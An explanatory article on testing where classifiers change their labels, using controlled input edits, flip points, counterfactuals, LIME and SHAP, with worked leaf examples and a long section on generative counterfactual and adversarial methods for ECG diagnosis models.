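# Probing a classifier's decision boundary with controlled input edits and local explanations

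## Decision boundaries, controlled edits and local explanations

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input, such as an email, a photograph or a row of measurements, to a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". In machine learning, a program fits this rule to training data, which are inputs that already have labels naming their class. Developers usually judge the classifier by its accuracy, the share of new inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the class. Test data from the same source will not reveal the shortcut, because it works there too.

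Researchers have two more direct ways to find out what a classifier depends on. They can change an input in a controlled way and see when the label changes, or they can compute a local explanation, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Both start from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes from one class to another.

### The boundary and the margin

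Suppose a classifier tells the leaves of two plant species, A and B, apart by their length $x_1$ and width $x_2$ in centimetres. It computes a score,

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 24,$$

and returns A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Many classifiers also turn the score into an estimated probability of class A, through the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that a score of 0 becomes a probability of 1/2. The decision boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 24$. For more than two classes, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, take the score of one class minus the highest score among the others, and the boundary of that class lies where the difference is zero. Text has no continuous surface between one sentence and the next. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, therefore define the boundary as the division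 of all possible inputs into labels, which amounts to the same thing wherever a surface does exist.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary. A leaf 6 cm long and 4 cm wide has a score of 10. For a straight boundary, the margin is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, here $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so the margin is 2 cm and the nearest boundary point is a leaf of 4.8 by 2.4 cm. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so this division doesn't give their margins. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) instead search for the closest input at which two classes receive equal outputs. The search can return a point that is not quite the closest.

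The size of a margin depends on how distance is measured. If the width is recorded in millimetres and the length stays in centimetres, the classifier gives every leaf the same label, but the nearest boundary point moves to a leaf about 2.7 cm long and 4.0 cm wide. Once the distance measure is fixed, one can ask how many inputs lie close to the boundary. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses the term "boundary susceptibility probability" for the chance that a random input has a differently labelled point within a chosen radius.

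### Learned, expert and optimal boundaries

The line in the leaf example is a learned boundary, where the trained model changes its label. The expert boundary is where a competent person, or an accepted criterion, would change it. A third, from statistics, is the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which assigns an input with features $x$ to class A when the probability $\eta(x)$ that it belongs to A is at least $1/2$. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* uses this classifier as the benchmark because no other rule makes fewer errors on average. The two classes are equally probable on the Bayes boundary. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives this by multiplying each class's overall frequency by how common the input is within that class, then comparing the two products.

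"Optimal" here means the best that the given features allow. If 60 of every 100 leaves of a certain length and width belong to species A, the Bayes classifier labels all 100 as A and gets 40 wrong. A botanist who also examines the veins might get all 100 right. Label noise (wrong labels in the data) can also be hard to distinguish from real ambiguity in such mixed regions.

The threshold of 1/2 is optimal only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing an A is nine times as bad as a false A, the rule with the lowest expected loss predicts A whenever its probability is at least 1/10, which moves the boundary. The optimal boundary therefore depends on the population, the features and how bad each error is, whereas an expert criterion may depend on none of these. A learned boundary can be close to the optimal boundary but far from the expert criterion.

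### Edit paths and flip points

A controlled edit changes an input in a way whose kind and size the experimenter chooses, with the rest held as fixed as possible. An edit path is a series of such edits. Write it as $x(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, where $x(0)$ is the original and $x(1)$ is an input of another class. The simplest path is a straight line,

$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x(0) + t\,x(1).$$

The flip point is the value of $t$ at which the model's label changes. (For Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, any point on the boundary is a flip point, with or without a path.)

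The straight line from the leaf of 6 by 4 cm to one of 2 by 1 cm is 5 cm long. The score at a fraction $t$ of the way along it is $10 - 24t$, which reaches zero at $t = 5/12$, or about 0.417. The classification therefore flips after 2.08 cm, slightly more than the margin of 2 cm. A flip point on any path gives only an upper limit on the margin, since there may be a shorter way across in another direction.

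Usually nobody can solve for the flip point with a formula, but anyone who can query the classifier can find it by repeated halving:

1. Check that the labels at $t=0$ and $t=1$ differ.
2. Query the classifier at the midpoint, $t = 0.5$.
3. If the midpoint still has the original label, keep the later half of the path. Otherwise keep the earlier half.
4. Repeat with the half just kept.

On the leaf path, the midpoint has a score of −2, so the label has already changed and the search keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5. The next queries, at 0.25 and 0.375, return the original label, and the query at 0.4375 returns the new label. After these four queries, the flip point lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. After $k$ steps the remaining interval has length $2^{-k}$, so ten steps reduce it to less than a thousandth of the path.

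The halving search finds a label change, but not necessarily the first one if the path crosses the boundary more than once. Suppose the label changes from A to B at $t = 0.2$, back to A at 0.3, and to B again at 0.8. The first query, at 0.5, returns A, so the search discards the earlier half and converges on 0.8. This makes the original look four times as far from a label change along this path as it is. A path that begins and ends in the same class can also cross the boundary twice, but the search cannot start on it because it needs endpoints with different labels.

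The remedy is to query the classifier at many points along the path before halving. The number of points needed depends on how fast the score can change. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary set the spacing with a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on the change in output per unit of distance. An input with score $s$ then has no boundary point within $|s|/L$, so a shorter step cannot skip a crossing. If the classifier's outputs are random, a single wrong answer can also ruin a halving search, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out. On the leaf path, a false "A" at the first query would send the search into the later half, where every true answer is B, so it would settle on 0.5.

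### Four outcomes of an edit

A flip point depends only on the model's predictions, but whether the flip is an error depends on the correct label of the edited input. With two classes and an original input that the model labels correctly, an edit has four possible outcomes, because the prediction and the correct label can each change or stay the same.

| | Model's label stays the same | Model's label changes |
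|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | Model rightly ignores the edit | Adversarial example: model reacts to an edit that should not matter |
| **Correct label changes** | Contrast-set failure: model misses an edit that does matter | Model rightly follows the edit |

A counterfactual is an edited input that the model labels differently from the original, usually with as small an edit as possible. The definition does not depend on the correct label, so counterfactuals can appear anywhere in the right-hand column. Adversarial examples can appear only in the upper-right cell.

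Some researchers reject this distinction, because the same calculation can produce both. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the calculation as a search for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}).$$

The first term keeps the edit small, the second pushes the model's output $f(x')$ towards the desired label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) concludes from this shared form that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. On that view, they differ in what their features mean to people, who can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in scattered pixels. Freiesleben replies by imagining a classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label. One could still turn a handwritten 3 into a similar-looking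 9 and get the label 9, which is a counterfactual, but no adversarial example would exist. This reply seems decisive. It matters in practice because the formula contains no correct label, so someone has to look at the edited input to tell which row of the table the result belongs to.

Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be closer to the original input than an attack needs to be. Suppose a counterfactual changes both the salary and the sex on a rejected loan application, when a higher salary alone would have been enough for approval. The applicant will wrongly suspect that sex bias affected the decision.

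Work on invariance, a model's failure to respond to a change, developed a theory for the lower-left cell. A model can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines these two failures using an oracle, a judge of the correct label such as a person, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes them as complementary. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) replaces the ideal oracle with several people who label the edited input, and counts the correct label as changed only when more than 70% of them agree on a different one. Contrast sets, groups of test inputs made by small edits that mostly change the correct label, are used to find failures in this cell. Gardner and colleagues call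 adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.

### Edits that leave the real data

Some edited inputs can't go in the table because they have no correct label. Experts may disagree about them, or nothing like them may exist. If neither species grows leaves wider than they are long, the boundary point at 2.7 by 4.0 cm belongs to neither. The classifier will still label it, because its formula returns a score for any pair of numbers, but no training example showed where the boundary should run in that region.

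Better training on real data would not remove the problem. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that even a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples when the real data do not fill the space of possible inputs, because its labels are optimal where data occur but arbitrary elsewhere. A label flip at an unnatural input is weak evidence about how the model separates real classes, though it may still interest an attacker, who can submit any input.

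The risk is greatest with images. Freiesleben argues that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of pixel values and that their classes lie far apart in that space, so a search for a nearby input with another label will probably end outside the training data. Freiesleben also argues that the closest adversarial examples are often realistic images, though they resemble nothing in the training set.

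Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, try to keep the search among realistic inputs by running the halving search from the input towards nearby training examples of the other class. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, so for images they move between compressed descriptions instead, which a variational autoencoder (a network that shortens an image to a list of numbers and rebuilds it) learns from the training data. The rebuilt image can receive a different label from the original before any edit, so an experimenter must check the unedited reconstruction first.

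### LIME and SHAP

A flip point gives the place of a label change along one path. A local explanation tries to divide responsibility among all the features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method known as LIME, which proceeds as follows:

1. Break the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches in an image.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random, and record the classifier's output for each.
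3. Give each copy $z$ a weight $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using these weights and only a few of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The share of feature $i$ is

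$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order.

An example with two words can illustrate both methods. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is positive, and the review contains the words "not" and "bad". A word marked "unknown" has been deleted. The figures are invented.

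| Words kept | Classifier's output | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.7 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| neither | 0.5 | 1/16 |

SHAP averages a word's effect on the output over the orders in which the words can be added. Adding "not" first changes the output by −0.1 (0.5 to 0.4), and adding it second changes it by +0.6 (0.1 to 0.7), so its SHAP value is +0.25. Adding "bad" first changes the output by −0.4, and adding it second changes it by +0.3, so its SHAP value is −0.05. The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the outputs for the empty text (0.5) and the full text (0.7).

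The weighted fit of LIME gives +0.5 to "not" and +0.2 to "bad". Its sign for "bad" is the opposite of SHAP's, though neither result is an error. LIME puts most weight on copies close to the original, where deleting "bad" lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4. SHAP gives equal weight to the effect of "bad" on its own. Lundberg and Lee prove that a LIME-style fit returns the Shapley values under one particular set of weights, which forces the fit to match the model's output exactly on the intact and empty inputs. With LIME's usual weights, the fit need not match either output, and here it gives the intact review 0.67 instead of 0.7.

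For a linear score with independent features, the SHAP share reduces to $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If the average leaf measures 4 by 3 cm, the leaf of 6 by 4 cm owes 6 points of its score to length and 4 to width, although width has the larger weight in the formula. The starting point must be the average score, here 0. (The corollary as Lundberg and Lee print it starts from the constant term, −24, and from there the shares would not reach the score of 10.)

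Both methods can produce the unnatural inputs described above. The common shortcut for SHAP assumes that features are independent and fills in a missing one from other examples, so it may combine one leaf's length with another's width. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, object that LIME's random deletions produce copies unlike the training data, and suggest sampling real inputs from the neighbourhood instead. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model cannot describe a score that bends sharply near the input, and that a list of patches cannot explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because all of it is sepia. The fitting also adds uncertainty, according to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019).

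For questions about boundaries, though, the objection from Vlassopoulos and colleagues is the most serious. LIME and SHAP sample around the input, not around the boundary. If every altered copy of the leaf stays within half a centimetre of the original, none comes near a boundary 2 cm away, and the explanation describes the slope of the score inside class A. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know what would have reversed the decision, and the features that slightly change the score may not be the ones that would reverse it. An experimenter can test whether they are the same for a given classifier by editing the features that the explanation ranks highest.

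### Three kinds of distribution shift

So far the data have stood still. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. If $P(x,y)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ together with correct label $y$, it factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Covariate shift changes the input distribution $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$. For example, collectors might bring in more small leaves, but a leaf of any given size is as likely to be an A as before. The optimal boundary therefore stays the same. Accuracy can still fall if more inputs now land where the learned boundary is badly placed.

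A shift in the class frequencies changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x \mid y)$. For example, species A becomes rarer while its leaves look the same. This shift moves the optimal boundary. Suppose the leaf score gives correct probabilities when both species are equally common, and A then falls to one leaf in ten. The odds of A drop by a factor of nine for every leaf, and the boundary moves from a score of 0 to a score of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, which is 0.44 cm further into A's region. Many authors call this label shift, but Rahnama and Boström use that term for a change in the model's outputs.

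The remaining kind is a shift in the relation between input and label, a change in $P(y \mid x)$ that new class frequencies do not explain. Botanists might redraw the expert boundary between the two species, so that leaves once correctly labelled A now count as B. The new inputs may look exactly like the old ones, so detecting the change requires new correct labels rather than a comparison of measurements.

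## Heart recordings: editing the waveform until the diagnosis changes

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and has 12 channels, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. Doctors use ECGs to diagnose abnormal heart rhythms, damage to the heart muscle and some imbalances in the blood, and neural networks can now make many of the same diagnoses.

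ECGs are well suited to comparing a classifier's decision boundary with an expert's, because cardiologists define some of their criteria as numbers. They diagnose first-degree heart block, a slow passage of the signal from the upper to the lower chambers, when the PR interval is longer than 200 milliseconds. An experimenter can gradually lengthen that interval and note where a classifier changes its label. For diagnoses without such a number, a program can search for an edit that changes the label, but it is harder to tell whether that edit makes medical sense.

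### The parts of a heartbeat

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P wave | A small bump as the upper chambers (atria) activate |
| QRS complex | A sharp spike as the lower chambers (ventricles) activate; R is its upward peak and S the dip after it |
| T wave | A broad bump as the ventricles recover |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex |
| RR interval | Time from one R peak to the next, which gives the heart rate |
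| QT interval | Time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave; QTc is the same interval corrected for heart rate |

In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the RR intervals become irregular. Too much potassium in the blood makes the T waves taller, the PR interval longer and the QRS complex wider.

### Lengthening the PR interval

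Suppose a recording has a PR interval of 160 ms and a steady rate of 75 beats a minute, or 800 ms per beat. (All figures in this example are invented.) The correct label is "no block". The experimenter moves every P wave 10 ms earlier, fills the gap before the QRS complex with flat baseline, and runs the classifier to get its score, the estimated probability of first-degree block. The experimenter repeats these steps until the interval reaches 260 ms.

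Even this simple edit changes more than one thing, because moving the P wave earlier also shortens the pause after the previous T wave. Leaving the P wave in place and delaying everything after it would preserve that pause but lengthen every beat. An extra 75 ms per beat would slow the heart from 75 to about 69 beats a minute, and a classifier that responds to heart rate might change its diagnosis for that reason. Moving the P wave is the cleaner edit because it leaves the heart rate, the QRS complex and the T wave unchanged.

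Two classifiers might return these scores:

| PR interval (ms) | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 170 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 180 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 190 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 210 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 220 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 230 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 240 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 260 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Each column forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the PR interval. Classifier 1 reaches 0.5 at 200 ms, exactly where the expert criterion changes. Classifier 2's curve has the same shape but is shifted 35 ms to the right, so its flip point is 235 ms. Between 200 and 235 ms, classifier 2 misses a block that a cardiologist would diagnose, which is a contrast-set failure in the earlier table of outcomes. A classifier that flipped at 180 ms would make the opposite error, reporting a block between 180 and 200 ms, where a cardiologist would not.

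A late flip may mean only that the cutoff is too high. Classifier 2 gives a score of 0.03 at 200 ms, so if the hospital counted every score above 0.03 as a block, the flip point would move to 200 ms without any retraining. This fix works only if other recordings behave the same way. If the flip comes at 205 ms in patients with slow heart rates and at 260 ms in patients with fast ones, no single cutoff can correct both, and the score must depend on something besides the PR interval. The test therefore needs many recordings, and the experimenter should report the spread of the flip points as well as their average.

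### Searching for an edit with a generator

An experimenter who lengthens the PR interval by hand must already suspect that it matters. *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) introduced GCX, a method that searches for the edit automatically. ("XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence.) Researchers use image generators on medical scans in much the same way.

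GCX depends on a generator, $G$, a neural network that turns a list of numbers $w$ into an ECG. A later paper from the same group, Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, gives the working parts in more detail. Its generator is a StyleGAN2, a design that comes from image generation, and it learned from 300,000 12-lead ECGs in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. During training, a second network tries to tell real ECGs from generated ones, and the generator adjusts until its ECGs pass as real. The search for a counterfactual then runs as follows:

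1. An encoder, $E$, converts the patient's recording $x$ into a list $w_0 = E(x)$. Its training minimises $\lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert^2$, the squared difference between the recording and the version that $G$ rebuilds from the list.
2. The classifier $f$ scores the rebuilt recording $G(w_0)$.
3. The program computes a loss, $L(w) = -\log f_{\text{target}}(G(w))$, which is small when the classifier gives the target diagnosis a high probability.
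4. It moves $w$ a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: $w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ sets the length of the step.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, and a clinician compares the final $G(w)$ with the original recording.

Some models predict a quantity, such as the potassium level, instead of a class. For these models, GCX makes one edited ECG with a higher prediction than the original and another with a lower one. The versions produced along the way form an edit path. Jang and colleagues (2024) show one path on which the predicted potassium rises from 2 to 7 millimoles per litre, and another on which the probability of atrial fibrillation rises from 0.01 to 0.92.

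The search can change only $w$, so every result is an ECG that $G$ can produce. This helps keep the edits plausible but doesn't guarantee it. $G$ makes realistic ECGs from lists like those used in its training, but the search follows the classifier and may reach lists unlike any of them. The loss also has no term for the size of the edit, unlike the formula Freiesleben uses for counterfactuals, so only the starting point and the limited number of steps keep the result near the original. A GCX edit is therefore not the smallest edit that changes the diagnosis, and its size does not measure the margin. The loss also has no term to keep the heart rate fixed while the search raises the predicted potassium.

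### Eight models, six with a known answer

The 2024 study applied GCX to eight models trained on two public collections: PTB-XL, with 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, and MIMIC-IV, from which the researchers took 238,262 ECGs from 104,804 patients. One model classified atrial fibrillation and one estimated blood potassium. The other six predicted quantities that a program can measure directly on one lead:

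- the heights of the P, R and T waves
- the PR interval
- the RR interval
- the variability of the RR interval.

These six models matter most for judging the method, because the experimenter knows in advance what a good edit would change. For example, the PR interval should get longer when GCX raises the output of the PR model. It did, and it got shorter when GCX lowered the output. The other five quantities also moved in the expected direction. Jang and colleagues measured each recording before and after the edit and found that the changes were statistically significant. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the same eight models in *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* and report p < 0.01 for every difference.

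So GCX can find the quantity that a model predicts. The main results don't show whether it changes only that quantity, because they cover no others. For example, a longer PR interval might have come with a taller R wave. Statistical significance doesn't help either, because even a tiny change is significant with enough recordings, and the test doesn't cover features that nobody compared.

For potassium and atrial fibrillation, the edits produced the textbook signs. Raising the predicted potassium made the T waves taller, the PR interval longer and the QRS complex wider. Lowering it flattened the T waves and enlarged the P waves, among other known signs of low potassium. Raising the probability of atrial fibrillation removed the P waves and made the rhythm irregular. In their CoFE paper, Jang and colleagues report the sizes of similar edits on 1,000 recordings. As the probability of atrial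 fibrillation rose, the average P wave fell from 0.09 to 0.04 millivolts and the variability of the RR interval rose from 46 to 85 ms. As the predicted potassium rose, the T wave grew from 0.18 to 0.58 millivolts and the QRS complex widened from 96 to 122 ms.

These figures compare the edited ECGs with the original recordings, not with the unedited reconstructions $G(w_0)$. If the generator tends to flatten small waves, some of the drop from 0.09 to 0.04 millivolts is reconstruction error.

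An edit that agrees with the textbook also doesn't show that the classifier uses every feature the edit changed. In real patients, high potassium makes the T wave taller and the QRS complex wider. A generator that learns from real patients can link the two changes, so a search that raises the T wave also widens the QRS complex. The edit would then look medically correct even if the classifier did not use QRS width. A direct test could widen the QRS complex without changing the T wave and check whether the predicted potassium rises.

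High potassium can also slow the heart and disturb conduction, but GCX produced neither of these textbook signs. Jang and colleagues treat this as a limitation that more varied training data might overcome. It is equally possible that the potassium model learned to make predictions without those signs. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to slow the heart rate in a recording by hand and run the model on the result.

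### Weak hearts with left bundle branch block

The PR interval is an easy case because the criterion refers to the ECG itself. Weak pumping by the left ventricle is harder because no ECG measurement defines it. Doctors diagnose it with an ultrasound scan, which gives the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pushes out with each beat. Left bundle branch block makes the task harder still because it delays the electrical signal to the left ventricle, which distorts the QRS complex whether or not the heart pumps well.

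*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four classifiers that screen for left ventricular systolic dysfunction (LVSD) in patients with left bundle branch block (LBBB). LVSD means weak pumping, defined here as an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The first classifier was a general model trained on 364,845 ECGs of all kinds from four hospitals. The second started from the general model and was trained further on ECGs with LBBB. The other two were trained only on ECGs with LBBB. The test set was 1,334 ECGs from 468 patients at a hospital whose data the researchers had held back.

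The usual measure of accuracy for such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ECG with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The general model reached 0.899 and the further-trained version 0.903, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two specialised models reached 0.879 and 0.841.

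The decision boundary depends on the cutoff, unlike the AUROC. At its preset cutoff, the general model caught 96.6% of the ECGs with weak pumping and correctly cleared only 41.3% of the others. With the same scores but a cutoff of 23.5 on its scale of 0 to 100, it caught 90% and cleared 70.2%. Any report of a flip point for this classifier therefore needs to include the cutoff.

To see what drove the score, Lee and colleagues applied GCX to a median beat, a single representative beat computed from the whole recording, and raised the score step by step. The R waves grew and the S waves became shallower in several leads recorded from the arms and legs. In the chest leads nearest the breastbone, the deep S wave typical of the block narrowed. In the chest leads on the left side, the late part of the R wave and the T wave grew. The QRS complex and the QTc interval also lengthened as the score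 rose.

These results come from one representative patient, and another patient's ECG might need a different edit to raise the score. Lee and colleagues also checked the whole test set and found that higher scores went with longer QRS complexes and QTc intervals. That check is weak because patients with weak hearts had longer QRS complexes on average (165 ms against 149 ms), so any accurate classifier would give higher scores to longer QRS complexes, even if it relied on some other sign of the disease. The researchers say they have not tested whether cardiologists find the edits useful or how well the edits match expert reasoning.

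*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* has a similar problem but makes a more modest claim. It also uses a generative model to alter single heartbeats, starting with beats from 56 patients, and puts the results through several rounds of human review. It presents these results as a way to generate hypotheses. The edits in the bundle branch block study should be treated the same way until someone repeats them on many patients.

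The expert boundary is less firm here than in the PR example. The general model flagged some patients whose scans had shown an ejection fraction above 40%, which the study counted as errors. During follow-up, 38% of those patients developed weak pumping, compared with 8.5% of the patients the model had correctly cleared. The association held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. The model may therefore have detected early signs of disease in some of the flagged patients, in which case a learned boundary that patients cross before the official one could be an advantage.

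Nine of the 11 authors work for Medical AI, the South Korean company behind the general model, and own stock in it. The 2024 GCX study's seven authors are all employees of the company or its founder, and its staff also wrote the CoFE paper. Most of the evidence for GCX therefore comes from people with a financial interest in its success. *UniCoMTE* (2025), which proposes a different counterfactual method, doubts that GCX carries over readily to other diagnoses or models. The bundle branch block study partly answers this doubt by applying GCX to a new diagnosis, but in only one patient. Counterfactuals in general have been used more widely. For example, Tanyel, Atmaca and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable ECG analysis for myocardial infarction detection through counterfactuals*, used them to examine how a model separates heart attack patients from healthy people.

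### Flips that clinicians cannot see

A classifier can pass the PR test and still change its diagnosis for no visible reason. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on a network that had won a 2017 competition to detect atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs. A standard attack nudges every reading in the direction that most increases the network's error. On an ECG, this leaves small square steps that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues averaged the nudges over neighbouring readings, so the altered trace stayed smooth.

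The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class. When asked to pick out the altered trace, they were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 95% for the unsmoothed attack. The researchers also added fresh noise to one altered trace 1,000 times, and the network got every version wrong, which indicates that the altered traces were not rare accidents.

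A flip at a PR interval of 200 ms, like any flip point, describes only one path, and an attack can find a much shorter one. One reply is that the two tests measure different things. An attack searches a vast number of directions for the worst one, which a patient's heart is unlikely to hit on by chance. The PR test shows how the classifier responds as a sign that doctors care about gradually changes. A hospital needs the PR test to check whether its classifier has learned the right criterion, and an insurer worried about doctored recordings needs the attack. Han and colleagues suggest that people resist such attacks because they rely on coarse features, such as the RR interval and the shape of the P wave, and that networks which favour coarse features would resist them better too. Their network is old, so the 74% figure is weak evidence about current classifiers.

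The attack is a bigger problem for GCX than for edits made by hand because both GCX and the attack follow the classifier's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. The generator makes it harder for GCX to produce the tailored noise of an attack, but does not rule it out. An edited ECG could show a wider QRS complex while a faint, unnoticed ripple flips the label. Researchers can test for this by copying only the visible change onto the original recording by hand. If the score does not change, the visible change did not flip the label.

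### Changes that the generator adds

A generator can also add visible changes of its own. In an example from *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026), an edit raises the probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrink and the RR intervals become irregular, as expected in atrial fibrillation, but Jang and Jo concede that the edit may also introduce irregular wave shapes that cannot be attributed directly to the disease. Two years earlier, the GCX study had treated a similar change, QRS complexes that varied in shape from beat to beat, as a sign that the method had captured the disease. Neither interpretation is based on a test of whether the classifier responds to wave shape.

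An unexpected change in a GCX edit therefore has two possible causes, and the 2024 study acknowledges both. The classifier may rely on a shortcut, which is an important finding, or the generator may have produced a pattern that no real heart makes. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) tries to reduce the second risk by building its edits from real recordings, aligned at their R peaks, and by limiting how much of the signal may change.

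Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, take a more direct approach and measure the ECG again after every edit. Their aim is to make training examples for a model that answers questions about ECGs, not to explain a classifier, but the procedure would suit either purpose. Each request names a target feature, the change wanted, and a list of protected features that should stay the same. A program then edits the waveform and remeasures it. If $f_k(S)$ is the value of feature $k$ in the original ECG $S$, and $S'$ is the edited ECG, the error on the target is

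$$E_{\text{target}} = \bigl|\,[f_k(S') - f_k(S)] - \Delta_k\,\bigr|,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the change requested. The drift of each protected feature $j$ is

$$E_{\text{protected},\,j} = \bigl|\,f_j(S') - f_j(S)\,\bigr|.$$

The program rejects the edit if either kind of error exceeds its tolerance. Suppose someone asks to lengthen the PR interval by 40 ms. After the edit, the PR interval has grown from 160 to 197 ms and the QRS complex from 96 to 99 ms. The PR interval is 3 ms short of its target and the QRS complex has drifted by 3 ms, so the edit would pass with a tolerance of 5 ms for each.

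In a run of 10,000 edited ECGs, the remeasured PR interval differed from the requested value by 7.71 ms on average. That error is small enough to distinguish a flip at 235 ms from one at 200 ms, but not from one at 230 ms. In a flip-point experiment, plotting the score against the remeasured interval would be better than plotting it against the requested one, because the classifier receives only the edited waveform.

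Physicians evidently found fault with some edits that measured correctly in milliseconds, and their ratings were lower than the measurements suggest. Two physicians reviewed 240 of the edited ECGs, at first without knowing what the edits were meant to achieve. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was 0.82 for reaching the target and 0.79 for preserving everything else. Ratings for PR edits were slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.78.

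Remeasurement would have answered the main question that the 2024 GCX study left open, because it shows whether the features that should have stayed the same did so. But it cannot detect the attack of Han and colleagues, because a change too faint for a cardiologist to see would probably leave every measured interval within its tolerance.

### Heat maps of the same recordings

The more common way to explain an ECG classifier is an attribution map (such as a saliency map), a heat map over the waveform marking the readings that most influenced the prediction. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, clinicians tend to treat these maps as reassurance after the fact and seldom change a patient's treatment because of them.

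A heat map shows which part of the ECG influenced the prediction, but not the direction of the effect or the threshold at which the diagnosis changes. In the PR example, a map could mark the same stretch between the P wave and the QRS complex for both classifiers, although one changes its diagnosis at 200 ms and the other at 235 ms. In the GCX study, the potassium model's saliency map marked the T wave, but only the edited ECGs showed that a taller T wave raised the prediction.

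An attribution map might still be useful if the location it highlights were dependable. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested this for 12 attribution methods, using 873,710 median beats from a Dutch hospital. They trained classifiers on nearly all of these beats and held out 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients for testing. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

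Arends and colleagues compared the maps of ten classifiers trained for the same task on the same data. They computed the correlation between different classifiers' maps of the same ECG, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means no relation. The average over all methods was 0.52, with a low of 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and a high of 0.82 for SmoothGrad. Of the nine diagnoses, first-degree heart block had the most consistent maps, with an average of 0.62. Retraining the classifier therefore noticeably changes the map even for this diagnosis, whose medical criterion is a single interval.

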